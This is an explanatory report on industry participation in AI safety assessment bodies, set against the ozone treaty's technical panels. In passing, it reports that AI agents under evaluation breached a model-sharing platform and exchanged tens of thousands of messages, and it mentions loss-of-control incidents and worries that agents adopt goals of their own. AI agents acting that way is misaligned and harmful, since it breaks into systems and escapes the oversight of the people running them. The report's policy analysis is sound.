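# Industry participation in technical assessment bodies for AI safety

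## What is a technical assessment body, and how do companies take part in one?

A technical assessment body is a group of experts that a government or an international organisation appoints to answer technical questions for policymakers. The experts do not decide policy. Such bodies exist wherever the law depends on specialist knowledge, as with food additives, medicines and industrial chemicals. For instance, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) has advised the parties to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-depleting substances, for more than three decades.

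Technical assessment bodies for AI are new. The UK and the US announced the first government AI safety institutes in November 2023. The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025, and the European Commission appointed its own panel in June 2026. Members and staff of these bodies try to establish what AI systems can do, how much harm they could cause and whether their safeguards work.

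Some of these bodies work mainly by reading existing research. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the UN panel's 40 members synthesise and analyse that research, and their annual report has to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The government institutes test models. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes safety evaluations as central to the early institutes in the UK, the US and Japan. Staff give a model a set of tasks to find out, for example, whether it helps with a cyberattack or with making a biological weapon. Unlike reading published papers, testing an unreleased model from outside requires access from the company that built it.

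### Regulators, standards committees and lobby groups

Unlike a regulator, an assessment body cannot order a company to act or punish it for refusing. Araujo and colleagues count this lack of regulatory powers among the defining traits of the first institutes, and they think it spared the institutes some bureaucracy and political trouble. The EU has both kinds of body. The AI Office enforces the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, and a scientific panel of 60 experts advises it. The panel can also send the office a "qualified alert", a formal warning about risks from a model. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), an alert needs at least a simple majority of the members, or 31 of the 60. The AI Office then decides how to respond.

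A standards committee writes specifications for companies to build to, and company engineers often do much of the drafting. These specifications set out good practice, whereas an assessment body reports findings of fact. The same people sometimes do both kinds of work. In 2024, for example, the US institute published draft guidelines on managing the misuse of powerful models, which is closer to standards work than to assessment.

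A lobby group may employ good scientists and publish accurate reports, but it exists to advance its members' interests. The EU's advisory forum, which the European Commission set up alongside the scientific panel, is harder to classify. According to the Commission, the forum's 174 selected members come from civil society, academia and industry, and they give technical advice on how to apply the AI Act. Some of them are there to argue for an interest group. The forum is an assessment body only in a loose sense, and this report includes it mainly because it is where the EU gives companies seats.

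Governments also put pressure on these bodies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* describes a fragile balance in which governments want assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to produce credible ones. Pressure from companies is harder to keep out because they own so much of the evidence.

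### The dilemma

Developers hold the unpublished test results, training details and incident records for their models. They also have a stake in the outcome of an assessment, because a finding that a model is dangerous can delay its launch or lead the regulator to intervene, while a finding that it is safe is worth money.

The UN panel's first thematic brief, released on 21 September 2026, covered a breach that summer at Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models. The intruders were AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, which OpenAI was evaluating. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. Because OpenAI ran the evaluation, outsiders need its records to find out what happened. UN Secretary-General António Guterres responded to the brief by encouraging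 experts from AI companies and safety institutes to engage with the panel.

The explanation of the breach also matters to the company. In the panel's reading, given in the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the immediate lesson is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity, and the graver worry is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that this reading turns corporate misbehaviour into a technical mystery and sidelines corporate liability. That is a little unfair to the panel, since its findings include the neglected security. But they have a point about the stakes, because a company is in a more comfortable position if its models have an unsolved scientific problem than if it skipped routine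 precautions.

A technical assessment body may miss the most important facts if it excludes companies, but if it includes them, the companies being assessed help with the assessment. No arrangement avoids both problems. A body can choose how companies take part, though, and the forms of participation differ greatly in how much influence they give.

### Seven forms of participation

Membership is the closest form of participation. An industry expert (someone whom an affected company employs or pays, or who holds a financial stake in one) joins the body in a personal capacity, taking no instructions from an employer or a government. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists staff of Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and the Russian bank Sberbank. The UN terms of reference exclude employees of the UN system but not employees of companies, though no more than two members may share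 an affiliation. Members take part in meetings, drafting and reviewing, so they have a say in which studies count and how the conclusions are worded. Their promise to take no instructions is valuable, but it doesn't remove their financial ties to companies. By contrast, members of the EU's scientific panel may not work for an AI developer during their term, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence.

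A company can instead hold a seat as a company. Its delegate openly speaks for the employer, which makes the advice easier to discount. The company can contribute to the body's opinions, and vote if the rules allow it, but its influence depends heavily on who holds the other seats. *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026), by ECNL, a civil society group with a member in the forum, reports that 36 of the 174 selected members, about a fifth, represent organisations registered as non-profit. ECNL asks whether the forum will become "another lobbying avenue for AI businesses". The count alone can't settle that, because universities and other public bodies may hold many of the remaining 138 seats.

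Companies also take part by reviewing drafts. Their staff send comments before publication, and the authors decide what to do with them. A reviewer who built the system can catch errors that outsiders would miss. The same reviewer can also press for milder wording, and readers will only find out if the body publishes the comments and its replies. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, a survey of research that governments commissioned at the first AI safety summit in 2023, named companies among its reviewers. The UN panel may consult outside experts "informally", a looser arrangement that need not leave a public record.

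A company has less influence when it gives evidence at a hearing. It chooses what to present and how to frame it, but the experts write the conclusions without the company. The EU panel's rules let the chair ask for a hearing when at least three members request one, and the participation and conclusions must appear on a public website. This makes hearings one of the easier forms of participation for outsiders to check.

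Supplying data or access to a model can give a company more influence than a seat on the body, even without a say over the report's wording, because it determines what the experts can find. A developer partly determines the result when it decides which version of a model the testers get and how many days before release they get it. In the UK and the US, companies have provided this access voluntarily; the US institute signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. Araujo and colleagues think it helps that the institutes belong to governments, since a company that refuses may expect stricter rules later. The EU can compel developers to provide information. The panel member in charge of a task can request it if at least a third of the members, 20 of the 60, agree. The AI Office then considers whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into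 account. If it approves, the Commission formally demands the information from the developer.

Funding is a less direct way to take part. A donor can affect which meetings happen, which questions get staff time and who can afford to attend, all without touching the report. The UN resolution encourages the private sector, along with states and foundations, to support the panel through voluntary contributions, and requires these to be public. Money can also reach a body's members through intermediaries. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported close ties between the UN panel and donors who had financed the AI companies it has assessed. A public list of contributions to the panel would not necessarily reveal such ties.

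Finally, a company can lend staff. An engineer spends a year at an institute, perhaps still on the company's payroll, and then goes back. This brings the company's people, and their habits of thought, into the daily work of designing tests and writing up results. Borrowed staff are tempting for a small body such as the US institute, which had $10 million and around a dozen staff in 2024, according to Araujo and colleagues. An institute that wants the skill without the divided loyalty can hire people outright, as the UK and US institutes did when they recruited well-known AI researchers. A hired engineer leaves the company's payroll but may still own shares in the company and have friends there.

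### Conflict of interest, bias, capture and proprietary information

Critics of industry participation use several words as if they meant the same thing. They don't, and the remedies differ.

A conflict of interest is an interest that impairs an expert's objectivity, or would appear to a reasonable person to impair it, or that gives someone an unfair advantage. An engineer who owns shares in a developer and sits on the panel that rates its new model has a conflict even if she judges the model fairly, because the term describes her situation rather than her conduct. The interest doesn't have to be corporate. When the General Assembly appointed the UN panel, Ukraine raised a possible conflict involving an expert whom Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

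The usual first step is a declaration of interests, a written statement of the jobs, shares, grants and family ties that bear on the work. Every member of the EU panel has to make one publicly available, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. EFSA's *Trusted science* explains that staff at the EU's food safety agency screen each declaration and decide whether an interest amounts to a conflict, and that unconditional restrictions apply to people whom the food industry employs. Where a conflict affects only some of the work, the expert is excluded from that part, which is called recusal. Similarly, if a member of the EU panel also runs evaluations for the Commission and this could compromise a task on the panel, the Commission gives the task to someone else.

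Bias is a tendency to favor some conclusions over others, whether or not the person has an interest in the outcome. A researcher who has spent ten years building content filters will probably rate them more highly than an outsider would, even if she owns no shares and has never worked for a developer. Her declaration of interests would be blank, so including people with different backgrounds helps more with this kind of bias than requiring declarations does.

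Capture is a lasting shift in a whole body's conclusions away from the public interest and towards the industry it assesses, caused by that industry. Suppose an institute relies on developers for early access to models. After each critical report, a company gives it slower access the next time. The staff notice, and over five years their reports become milder. This can happen even if no staff member has a conflict of interest. A single mistaken report that happens to please a company is not capture. Araujo and colleagues take this risk seriously for the government institutes, whose access depends on goodwill. They suggest more transparency and leaving regulation to other agencies, though they also see a case for combining technical experts and regulatory power in one body.

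Proprietary information covers trade secrets and other commercially confidential information, such as training methods, unpublished test results, and model weights (the numbers a model acquires in training, which someone else would need to run a copy). For example, a list of the sources in a training set and their proportions could save a rival months of work. Companies have a fair claim to keep such information from competitors. But it may also be embarrassing, and it is hard for an outside assessor to tell whether a company is withholding it for that reason or to protect its commercial value.

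### The main AI bodies in late 2026

Several of these bodies are only a few months old. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced both EU groups on 1 June. The forum first met on 19 June, according to the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2026), which has a permanent seat on it. In July ECNL reported that the forum still had no rules of procedure and no co-chairs, and in August the members had yet to vote on the rules. The European Commission called a special meeting of the scientific panel for 9 October on incidents in which people lost control of models. The two older institutes have changed their names since 2024 and are now the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

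The pool of experts is also smaller than it looks, because some people serve on several bodies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for example, co-chairs the UN panel, sits on the EU panel and chairs the International AI Safety Report.

| Body and what it assesses | Company participation it allows |
|---|---|
| EU scientific panel: general-purpose AI models, their systemic risks and how to evaluate them | No current employees of developers as members; evidence at hearings; data on formal request |
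| EU advisory forum: how to apply the AI Act, including technical standards | Seats for industry, start-ups included |
| UN scientific panel: existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI | Employees as members in a personal capacity; informal consultation; publicly disclosed funding |
| International AI Safety Report: existing research on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI | Review of drafts (2025 edition) |
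| UK AI Security Institute: dangerous capabilities and safeguards of advanced models | Voluntary access to models, including before release |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation: capabilities and risks of advanced models | Voluntary testing agreements (first signed in 2024) |

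## How did the ozone treaty's panels work with industry experts on them, and when did they fail?

The AI bodies have almost no record to judge, but TEAP's goes back to 1989. It includes a celebrated success and a bitter dispute under much the same rules. The success was ending most production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which companies used in refrigerators, spray cans and foams and to clean electronics, and of halons, gases that put out fires. The dispute was over methyl bromide, a gas farmers use to kill soil pests. In both cases, people with ties to the affected industries sat on the expert committees.

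### From a question to a decision

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 requires its parties, the countries that have joined it, to review its controls at least every four years with the help of expert panels. Mostafa Tolba, who then ran the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), set up the first panels without asking the parties and got their endorsement eight months later. The four panels covered atmospheric science, environmental effects, technology and economics. The last two merged after 1990 to form the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP). Tolba let the technology panel organise itself by branch of industry so that it would attract engineers from companies. According to UNEP's *Report of the Task Force on Continuing TEAP Legacy* (2007), a history that TEAP members largely wrote themselves, this let the experts consider new technology before anyone had described it in a peer-reviewed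 journal.

The parties to the treaty typically start by asking a question. In 1990, for instance, they asked how soon it would be technically feasible to phase out methyl chloroform, a solvent, and what that would cost. A technical options committee then studies the question. Under UNEP's *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (TEAP), each committee has about 20 members and two co-chairs. The parties appoint the co-chairs, who choose the other members in consultation with TEAP and the governments concerned. The committee has to reach consensus, and its report must reflect any minority views. The report goes to TEAP, a group of 18 to 22 people that includes the committees' co-chairs. TEAP can attach comments, but it can change the report only to correct facts and wording, and only if the co-chairs agree. The parties then decide what to do.

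TEAP may present policy-relevant information, but it may not recommend a policy or judge a country's plans. Its members serve in a personal capacity. They may work for a government, but they may not currently represent a party. The terms the parties adopted in 1996 don't include this ban, and the 2007 history lists 14 TEAP members who also served on national delegations at some point, five of them as head or assistant head. Observers may not attend meetings, and only members and people they designate see the drafts, but anyone can submit information or comment on a report. Privacy makes it easier for an engineer to speak frankly in front of competitors, but it also stops outsiders from checking who argued for what.

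The panels' work costs the treaty little because members' employers or sponsors pay for their time. The treaty's trust fund covers travel only for experts from developing countries and former communist economies. UNEP's history puts the contribution at more than 4,000 working days in a typical year, worth about $2.6 million including travel, compared with $100,000 to $150,000 for TEAP's own running costs. An organisation without a sponsor would struggle to keep someone on a committee for long.

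### Why companies sent their engineers

Edward Parson, who wrote one of the main histories of the treaty, *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), offers an explanation for TEAP's success in *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change* (2002). A company's best engineers are valuable to it, and it has no obvious reason to lend them to people who are working out how to restrict its products. Most attempts at this kind of assessment fail for that reason, he argues: the companies stay away, or they take part and the result is either too vague to use or a defence of the status quo.

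Two American studies from 1979 show the usual pattern. The Rand Corporation and a National Academy of Sciences committee each asked how far the US could cut its use of CFCs. Both surveyed and interviewed people in industry, and the Academy put a few industry experts on its committee. Rand concluded that the US could cut its use by at most 25% at any price, and the Academy said 50%. Supporters of deeper cuts lacked the technical knowledge to refute these estimates. Ten years later, the treaty's first assessment found that countries could cut the five controlled CFCs by at least 95% by 2000.

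Technology had improved in the meantime, but Parson gives most of the credit to the companies' new situation. By 1989 the treaty already required a 50% cut in CFCs, and many people were calling for deeper cuts. A company that relied on CFCs would have to replace them whatever its engineers said in committee, so it had more to gain from finding alternatives that worked than from denying that any existed.

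The people with the most useful knowledge often worked for firms that bought CFCs rather than firms that made them. Electronics manufacturers, for example, used CFC solvents to clean circuit boards. Whether a new cleaner works depends on the boards, the solder and the production line, and a chemical company sees little of that. *Terpene Hydrocarbon Defluxing of Electronic Assemblies* (1989), a Bell Labs report, describes a cleaning process that used terpenes, a family of hydrocarbons, instead of CFCs. It isn't a TEAP document, but it is a good example of what a user firm could know. IPCC's *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* describes annual conferences where engineers presented papers on their progress in eliminating ozone-depleting substances from their own plants.

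TEAP's committees brought industry experts together with protection from antitrust law. In Parson's account, a committee could solve problems that were too hard for even the largest firm alone. Its members also learned which uses were difficult to convert and where new markets might open up, which was worth money to their employers. The engineers gained prestige and the chance to work with the best people from rival firms. Many then persuaded the rest of their industry to switch, so the assessments changed the industries they were assessing.

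The experts still had financial interests in the outcome. The organisers relied on them to check one another, and chose members whose knowledge overlapped but whose interests conflicted. An engineer whose firm sold one substitute would face advocates of another. Makers of substitutes as a group wanted a fast transition, while the firms that would have to buy them wanted more time. If one member exaggerated, another was likely to know better and have a reason to object. Parson found that TEAP's estimates of what was feasible usually proved accurate or a little cautious, and that critics called it too timid about as often as too bold.

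The sociologists Penelope Canan and Nancy Reichman put more weight on trust. For their book *Ozone Connections* (2002), they mapped the relationships among TEAP's members as of 1994. UNEP's history, which Canan helped to write, reprints the map as evidence of a highly cohesive group. The members called themselves the Ozone Clan. Reichman credits the co-chairs with making it possible for people from competing organisations to share ideas. This partly fits Parson's account, since rivals who don't trust each other at all will keep quiet. But a close-knit group can also stop questioning itself, and the map doesn't prove that members kept criticising each other's work rigorously. The conflicting interests Parson describes are a better safeguard of that criticism than trust is.

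He also describes two ways the arrangement failed. When companies believed they could still block further controls, they didn't send serious people, and the report was technically weak. When a finding was likely to make or cost a firm a lot of money, its experts held back what they knew.

### How halon production ended without a perfect substitute

Halons were a hard test for TEAP because they contain bromine, which destroys ozone about 40 times as effectively as the chlorine in CFCs, and no single alternative did everything they did. Drawing on earlier histories, the sociologist Brian Gareau, who is generally critical of the treaty's reputation, reports in *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out* (2010) that the halon committee could not at first agree that a full phase-out was possible. It settled for a 60% cut in production through more efficient use.

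The better answer came from examining how halons were used. Very little of the gas reached a dangerous fire. Users discharged it unnecessarily, including in equipment tests and training, and large quantities sat in existing cylinders. If users stopped wasting halons and managed the stock carefully, they could do without new production long before chemical substitutes were fully on the market. Halon production had ended by 1993, before CFC production did.

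Fire-protection specialists were well placed to see this and act on it. According to UNEP, Gary Taylor, a co-chair of the halon committee, also chaired the international fire-protection bodies that had the authority to halt testing and training with halons and to approve alternatives. An outside chemist might have proposed the same savings but could not have changed the profession's rules. Halon use has not entirely ended, and UNEP's list of the parties' decisions includes a recent one on the continuing use of one halon in aircraft.

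Gareau argues instead that the halon phase-out succeeded because it was efficient, and that the CFC phase-out would have stalled too if the substitutes had been poor. The first claim is fair, but the second is hard to reconcile with his own evidence, because the halon committee started without good substitutes and production still ended early.

### Who gained, and who sat on the committees

Gareau mainly argues that the CFC phase-out suited the largest producers. DuPont and ICI, the leading American and British producers, moved into hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which damage ozone only 2 to 10% as much as CFCs. Small competitors could not afford the change, and the new products earned up to ten times as much. In 1990 the parties set a non-binding end date of 2040 for HCFCs, which they brought forward to 2030 in 1992. If industry experts did bias TEAP's judgement on CFCs, they most likely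 did so in its advice on how long the world needed these transitional chemicals. Gareau shows that the producers had a motive, but not that the committees' advice was wrong.

The producers also joined late, because the organisers kept them out of the first assessment over their long record of obstruction. According to UNEP's history and Parson's account, they were excluded from the committees as well as the main panel, but Gareau writes that they could sit on the committees from the start. TEAP invited the producers in after 1990, once they supported the phase-out and were developing alternatives. The parties never again excluded the makers of a substance that was coming under control.

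Gareau also claims that industry supplied the majority of members on the CFC panels, and the membership records come close to confirming this. A chart in UNEP's history covers everyone who contributed to TEAP and its committees from 1989 to 2006, and industry accounts for 47% of the affiliations, about twice government's share. The chart doesn't support the statement in the history's text that "most" experts came from the affected industries. But it pools all the committees, including the one on methyl bromide, where government scientists were the largest group by 2004, so industry's share on the CFC committees was probably higher than 47% and may well have been over half. The exact share can't be calculated from the cumulative list of members, which gives each person's employer and country but not their committee.

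Members from industry, even when in the majority, had different interests. The list has people from DuPont, Dow and Solvay, which made the chemicals, and from Boeing, Whirlpool and Nortel, which had to find replacements. Some members had very close ties to industry. Nick Campbell of Arkema, a French producer of CFCs and their successors, sat on two committees while holding stock options in the company and chairing the technical committee of Europe's fluorocarbon producers, all of which he declared. In 2007, by contrast, the main panel's 22 members included one Dow employee, and most of the others came from universities, public agencies and consultancies.

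### Methyl bromide

In 1991 American growers used about 25,000 tonnes of methyl bromide, almost 40% of the world total. They used half of it on Florida tomatoes and California strawberries. The gas was an attractive target for the treaty because it acts quickly on ozone. By one estimate in Parson's book, each 10% cut in emissions could do as much good as bringing the whole CFC phase-out forward by up to three years. The parties added methyl bromide to the treaty in 1992.

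The methyl bromide committee began with 65 members, including staff from the companies that produced the chemical and had no plans to sell anything else. Parson's book describes widespread charges of bad faith. The producers and many users fought for a report saying there were no alternatives, and attacked the one that came out in 1994. People who led the process told Parson that they met the obstruction they had expected, but never got, from the CFC producers. Even so, Gareau's chronology shows that the committee's estimates of what was possible rose over the next few years.

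| Year | What the committee found | What the parties did |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | No viable alternative for less than 10% of 1991 use | Exempted quarantine and pre-shipment treatment |
| 1995 | Majority: a 50% cut is feasible by 2001; minorities put it at everything or only a few percent | Scheduled cuts of 25% by 2001 and 50% by 2005 |
| 1997 | A 75% cut is possible | Set a full phase-out for 2005 in industrialised countries, with exemptions for "critical" uses |
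| 1998 | Alternatives exist for 95% of uses | Asked in 1999 for a further report in 2003 |

The exemptions did more damage to the phase-out than the early reports did. To be exempt, a use of CFCs had to be necessary for health, safety or the functioning of society. The test for methyl bromide, which UNEP's *Methyl Bromide Technical Options Committee* (2004) reproduces, required that the lack of the gas would cause "a significant market disruption" and that no technically and economically feasible alternative suited the crop and the circumstances. It also set further conditions, such as minimising emissions, using up stocks first and having research on alternatives under way. But the parties asked TEAP to review only whether there were alternatives and whether these further conditions were met. They left it to the government applying for the exemption to decide whether losing the gas would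 significantly disrupt its own growers' market.

The committee's remaining question was also partly one of policy. A strawberry grower can nearly always switch to another treatment at some price, so whether an alternative is "economically feasible" depends on how much extra cost is acceptable. A task force of agricultural economists proposed a limit of $24 per kilogram, weighted by the damage to ozone, but the parties could not agree on the figure or even on the approach. The committee therefore had to apply a standard that the parties had never defined, under a mandate that forbade it to make policy.

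### The deadlock of 2003 and the meeting that broke it

The first applications arrived in early 2003, and the committee met in Cape Town in March and in Brussels in September. For each request, it could recommend approval, report that it was unable to do so, or ask for more information. Thirteen industrialised countries eventually requested exemptions, and the US request was by far the largest. *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion and Regulation of Methyl Bromide* (Morrissey, 2004), a report for the US Congress, puts the US request at 39% of the country's 1991 level for 2005 alone.

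The parties could not agree when they met in Nairobi that November. The American delegate warned that refusing the request "could shatter the fragile coalition within the United States" that supported such treaties. Gareau calls this a threat to withdraw. The delegate did not go that far, but Morrissey confirms that some members of Congress did threaten withdrawal.

The sources disagree about the committee's part in the deadlock. Gareau writes that the committee had found alternatives viable for every use in strawberries and tomatoes, and that the US overrode it. *Balancing Expertise* (2019), a chapter in a book on science advice and environmental treaties, says the parties reached an impasse because the committee declined to rule on whether the countries' claims were valid. If Gareau is right, the experts did their job and governments ignored them, but the chapter implies that the experts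 contributed to the deadlock by leaving governments to argue over the claims. The chapter's account fits better with UNEP's record, in which the committee repeatedly asked for guidance on economic feasibility and recommended one-year exemptions for some of the 2003 requests.

The parties held the treaty's first extraordinary meeting in Montreal in March 2004. They had given the committee revised guidance, and the committee now recommended most of the exemptions. One committee member objected, and while more than 300 delegates met inside, she set up a table outside with melons, herbs, pistachios and dates grown without methyl bromide.

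The delegates approved exemptions for one year. They also decided that countries applying in future should describe how they had judged economic feasibility, and that TEAP should assess each request by the applicant's method. This avoided the need for a common standard, but it gave applicants a good deal of control over the test. According to Morrissey, the final US allowance for 2005 was 37% of the 1991 level, only slightly less than the country had requested.

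That came to almost 10,000 tonnes. *Dangerous Holes in Global Environmental Governance* (Gareau, 2008) gives just over 5,000 tonnes for the US in 2007 and close to 700 for the EU. Based on the figures in Gareau's later paper, the US held more than 90% of all critical-use exemptions by 2009. US tonnage was shrinking, but other countries were giving up the gas faster.

### The committee in 2004

The Montreal meeting also ordered a review of the committee, and UNEP's background note for that review describes the committee's membership. By then it had 39 members, 27 from industrialised countries and 12 from developing ones. Government bodies employed 21 of them, mostly as researchers. The others included seven consultants, five academics, two people from fumigation companies and one from a Japanese fumigation association. None worked for a producer of methyl bromide, although the note doesn't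 identify the consultants' clients. Five of the 39 came from the US Environmental Protection Agency and the US Department of Agriculture, so the largest applicant's government had more than twice as many employees on the committee as the fumigation companies did.

Members from industrialised countries had to find their own funding to attend, usually from the government, organisation or company they worked for. The trust fund budgeted $55,000 per meeting for travel by members from developing countries. As an exception, it paid for most of the experts to attend a special meeting in California in February 2004.

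The recusal rules relied on members to report their own interests. A form listed 13 kinds of interest, from employment by an applicant to citizenship of the applicant's country, though members did not have to declare citizenship. A co-chair checked the classification and decided whether the member could take part fully, could stay but speak only to answer technical questions, or had to leave the room. Anyone who had helped to prepare an application, or had a financial or professional interest in the result, had to stay out of the discussion altogether. The form also listed working for the government body that forwarded the application, so the American officials' position counted as an interest under the rules. The co-chairs kept the forms. The parties adopted more detailed conflict-of-interest guidelines in 2012.

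### Was industry to blame?

Gareau argues that the methyl bromide committee worked under virtually the same conditions as the CFC and halon committees, except that it included producers from the beginning, and they had nothing to gain from alternatives. In his view, this led to disagreement over the science, which governments and growers who wanted delay used to their advantage.

The argument is convincing for the 1990s. Parson's interviews support it, as does Jonathan Banks, a long-serving co-chair of the committee, who pointed out that the methyl bromide industry made no alternatives and so had no business interest in them. TEAP recommended a smaller committee, with attention to whether members represented firms that sold alternatives. The argument also follows from Parson's theory, because the committee had plenty of industry experts but lacked a strong group of them who would profit from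 the phase-out and could challenge the producers' claims.

The presence of producers on the committee explains the exemptions less well. By 1998 the committee had found alternatives for 95% of uses, despite its quarrels. By 2004 it had no producers left, yet that year the parties approved the largest exemptions. If producers on the committee had been the main cause of the delay, progress should have sped up after they left.

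The American government's behaviour explains much more. It pushed for the exemption clause in 1997, asked for the most under it and got nearly everything it wanted. Gareau himself, in a 2008 paper, treats US protectionism as the main cause and links it to Californian growers' fear of losing markets to foreign competitors. The economic case for the exemptions rested on studies that the California Strawberry Commission helped to fund. Industry therefore had plenty of influence, but much of it reached the treaty through a national delegation, where no recusal form applied. This fits a remark in UNEP's history that TEAP had more trouble enforcing its code of conduct on government employees and their paid consultants than on people from industry. The remark is TEAP's judgment of itself, but TEAP had little reason to offend the governments that appoint it.

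The loose criteria made the pressure effective. Under the CFC test, the US would have had to show that cheap strawberries were critical to the functioning of society. The same history claims that TEAP only once recommended a larger exemption than the parties granted, in a 2005 Russian case over inhalers. If so, the governments were almost always at least as generous as their experts. The lack of a profitable substitute is harder to treat as a separate explanation, because it underlies the others. It led the producers to obstruct the committee, and it led American industry, which had helped push the CFC phase-out along, to mostly resist the one for methyl bromide.

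### What two cases can prove

Industry experts do not always protect their employers' products. Hundreds of them on the CFC and halon committees helped write reports concluding that the world could do without those products, often sooner than the treaty required. But the methyl bromide case shows that the same procedure, with its consensus rule and personal-capacity clause, does not guarantee this outcome.

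It is much harder to say which difference between the cases mattered most, because the substitutes, the exemption test, the producers' place on the committee and the attitude of the most powerful government all differed. The halon case helps a little, since it shows that a committee can succeed without a perfect substitute. But fire-protection firms could eliminate most of their halon use by avoiding waste, and growers who fumigate fields have no similarly easy way to cut back.

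TEAP's share of the credit is uncertain too. CFC use fell by about 95%, but the treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, and the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole had frightened governments and companies. Many of the most favorable assessments of the panel come from people who served on it or worked with it. Even the praise from an environmental group in UNEP's history is from David Doniger of the Natural Resources Defense Council, who was on the task force that wrote the history.

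No one ran a CFC assessment without industry after 1987 to compare with TEAP's. The closest comparison is the first assessment, in 1989, which included engineers from firms that used CFCs but none from firms that made them. It found that a 95% cut was feasible, so the case for including a chemical's users on a panel is much stronger than the case for including its makers.

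## How do the official AI panels use industry experts?

TEAP's organisers kept the makers of CFCs out of the first assessment but welcomed engineers from firms that used the chemicals. No official AI panel works quite like that. The EU keeps company staff off its scientific panel but gives companies seats on a separate forum. The UN lets company employees join its panel as individuals, and the International AI Safety Report let companies comment on a draft. Companies' knowledge therefore reaches the experts at a different stage in each case.

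### The EU's scientific panel

The panel helps the AI Office enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task. Under *Article 68*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, its members warn the office about systemic risks, help develop tests and benchmarks, and advise on how to classify models. A systemic risk is, roughly, a risk that the most capable models could do serious harm across the EU. Classification matters to developers because, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, those with models in the systemic-risk class have extra duties, such as reporting serious incidents and meeting cybersecurity requirements.

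The European Commission took applications from June to September 2025 and appointed 60 people, the legal maximum, on 1 June 2026. They serve renewable two-year terms. At least four fifths must be nationals of EU countries or of Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. According to the Commission, most members work in academia, and the others work in civil society, independent research or organisations linked to the public sector. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

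The ban on company staff may also apply to companies other than the big developers. The AI Act counts as a "provider" any organisation that develops an AI system and puts it into service under its own name, so a bank that builds its own system for screening loan applications is a provider. The bank's engineers would know a lot about how AI works in daily use, just as electronics manufacturers knew about cleaning circuit boards. If the Commission applies the definition strictly, it will exclude the kind of firm that served TEAP best.

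However, the ban applies only during the term of office, so former employees can join. Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, for example, both used to work at OpenAI. People like them know how a developer makes decisions, although their knowledge of its models goes out of date quickly.

For each task, the Commission can appoint a rapporteur to lead the work and two contributors. It consults the chair and considers expertise, availability, possible conflicts of interest and security. Most company knowledge reaches the panel while these three people gather evidence, through either a public hearing or a formal request for a developer's documents. Under the European Commission's rules, a hearing needs the support of only three members, while a request for documents needs 20. Inviting a company to talk is therefore the easiest way for members to learn from it, but also gives the company the most freedom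 to choose what it tells them.

The panel depends on the AI Office in some practical ways. The office and the Commission's research centre together provide the secretariat, and rapporteurs and contributors receive a fee only for tasks the office has requested. Members can start an alert on their own initiative, but that work is unpaid. This could limit how often busy academics look for problems that nobody has asked them about, though it poses little threat to the panel's independence from companies.

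The panel's strongest tool is an alert, which members can issue if they suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. The amount of computation used in training is one sign that a model meets those conditions, because the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The AI Office then has two weeks to process the alert. It can close the matter or start using its powers to demand information, evaluate the model and request changes. Only the rapporteur and contributors get access to any confidential documents the developer has supplied, so most members would vote on an alert without having seen them.

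The agenda of the special meeting on 9 October covered the loss-of-control incidents, how well people can monitor what models are doing, and recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI systems to build better AI systems. Developers know far more than outsiders about all of these, which makes the panel's work harder. A university researcher can study published models for signs of such behaviour, but she can't see how much of a company's research its own models now do unless the company reports it.

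### The EU's advisory forum

Companies that can't sit on the scientific panel can apply to the advisory forum. The European Commission didn't name the forum's members or break the total down by category when it announced the appointments in June, so ECNL's count of registered non-profits, about a fifth, remains the best guide to the balance. Europe's standards bodies and some EU agencies, including the cybersecurity agency ENISA, have permanent seats.

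The forum covers the whole AI Act, and its members advise on technical standards and on problems in applying the law. The panel concentrates on general-purpose models and their risks. Companies can therefore give their views on whether a standard is workable without taking part when the panel discusses whether a particular model is dangerous. This division is sensible, but a forum open to every interested sector won't necessarily include the people the panel most needs to hear from, such as the engineers who run a developer's safety tests.

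### Who sits on the UN panel

The UN began its selection with an open call in September and October 2025. According to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General*, three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. He then recommended 40 names to the General Assembly. The United Nations' *FAQ* lists criteria for expertise, range of disciplines, gender and geography, but none for how many members should come from companies.

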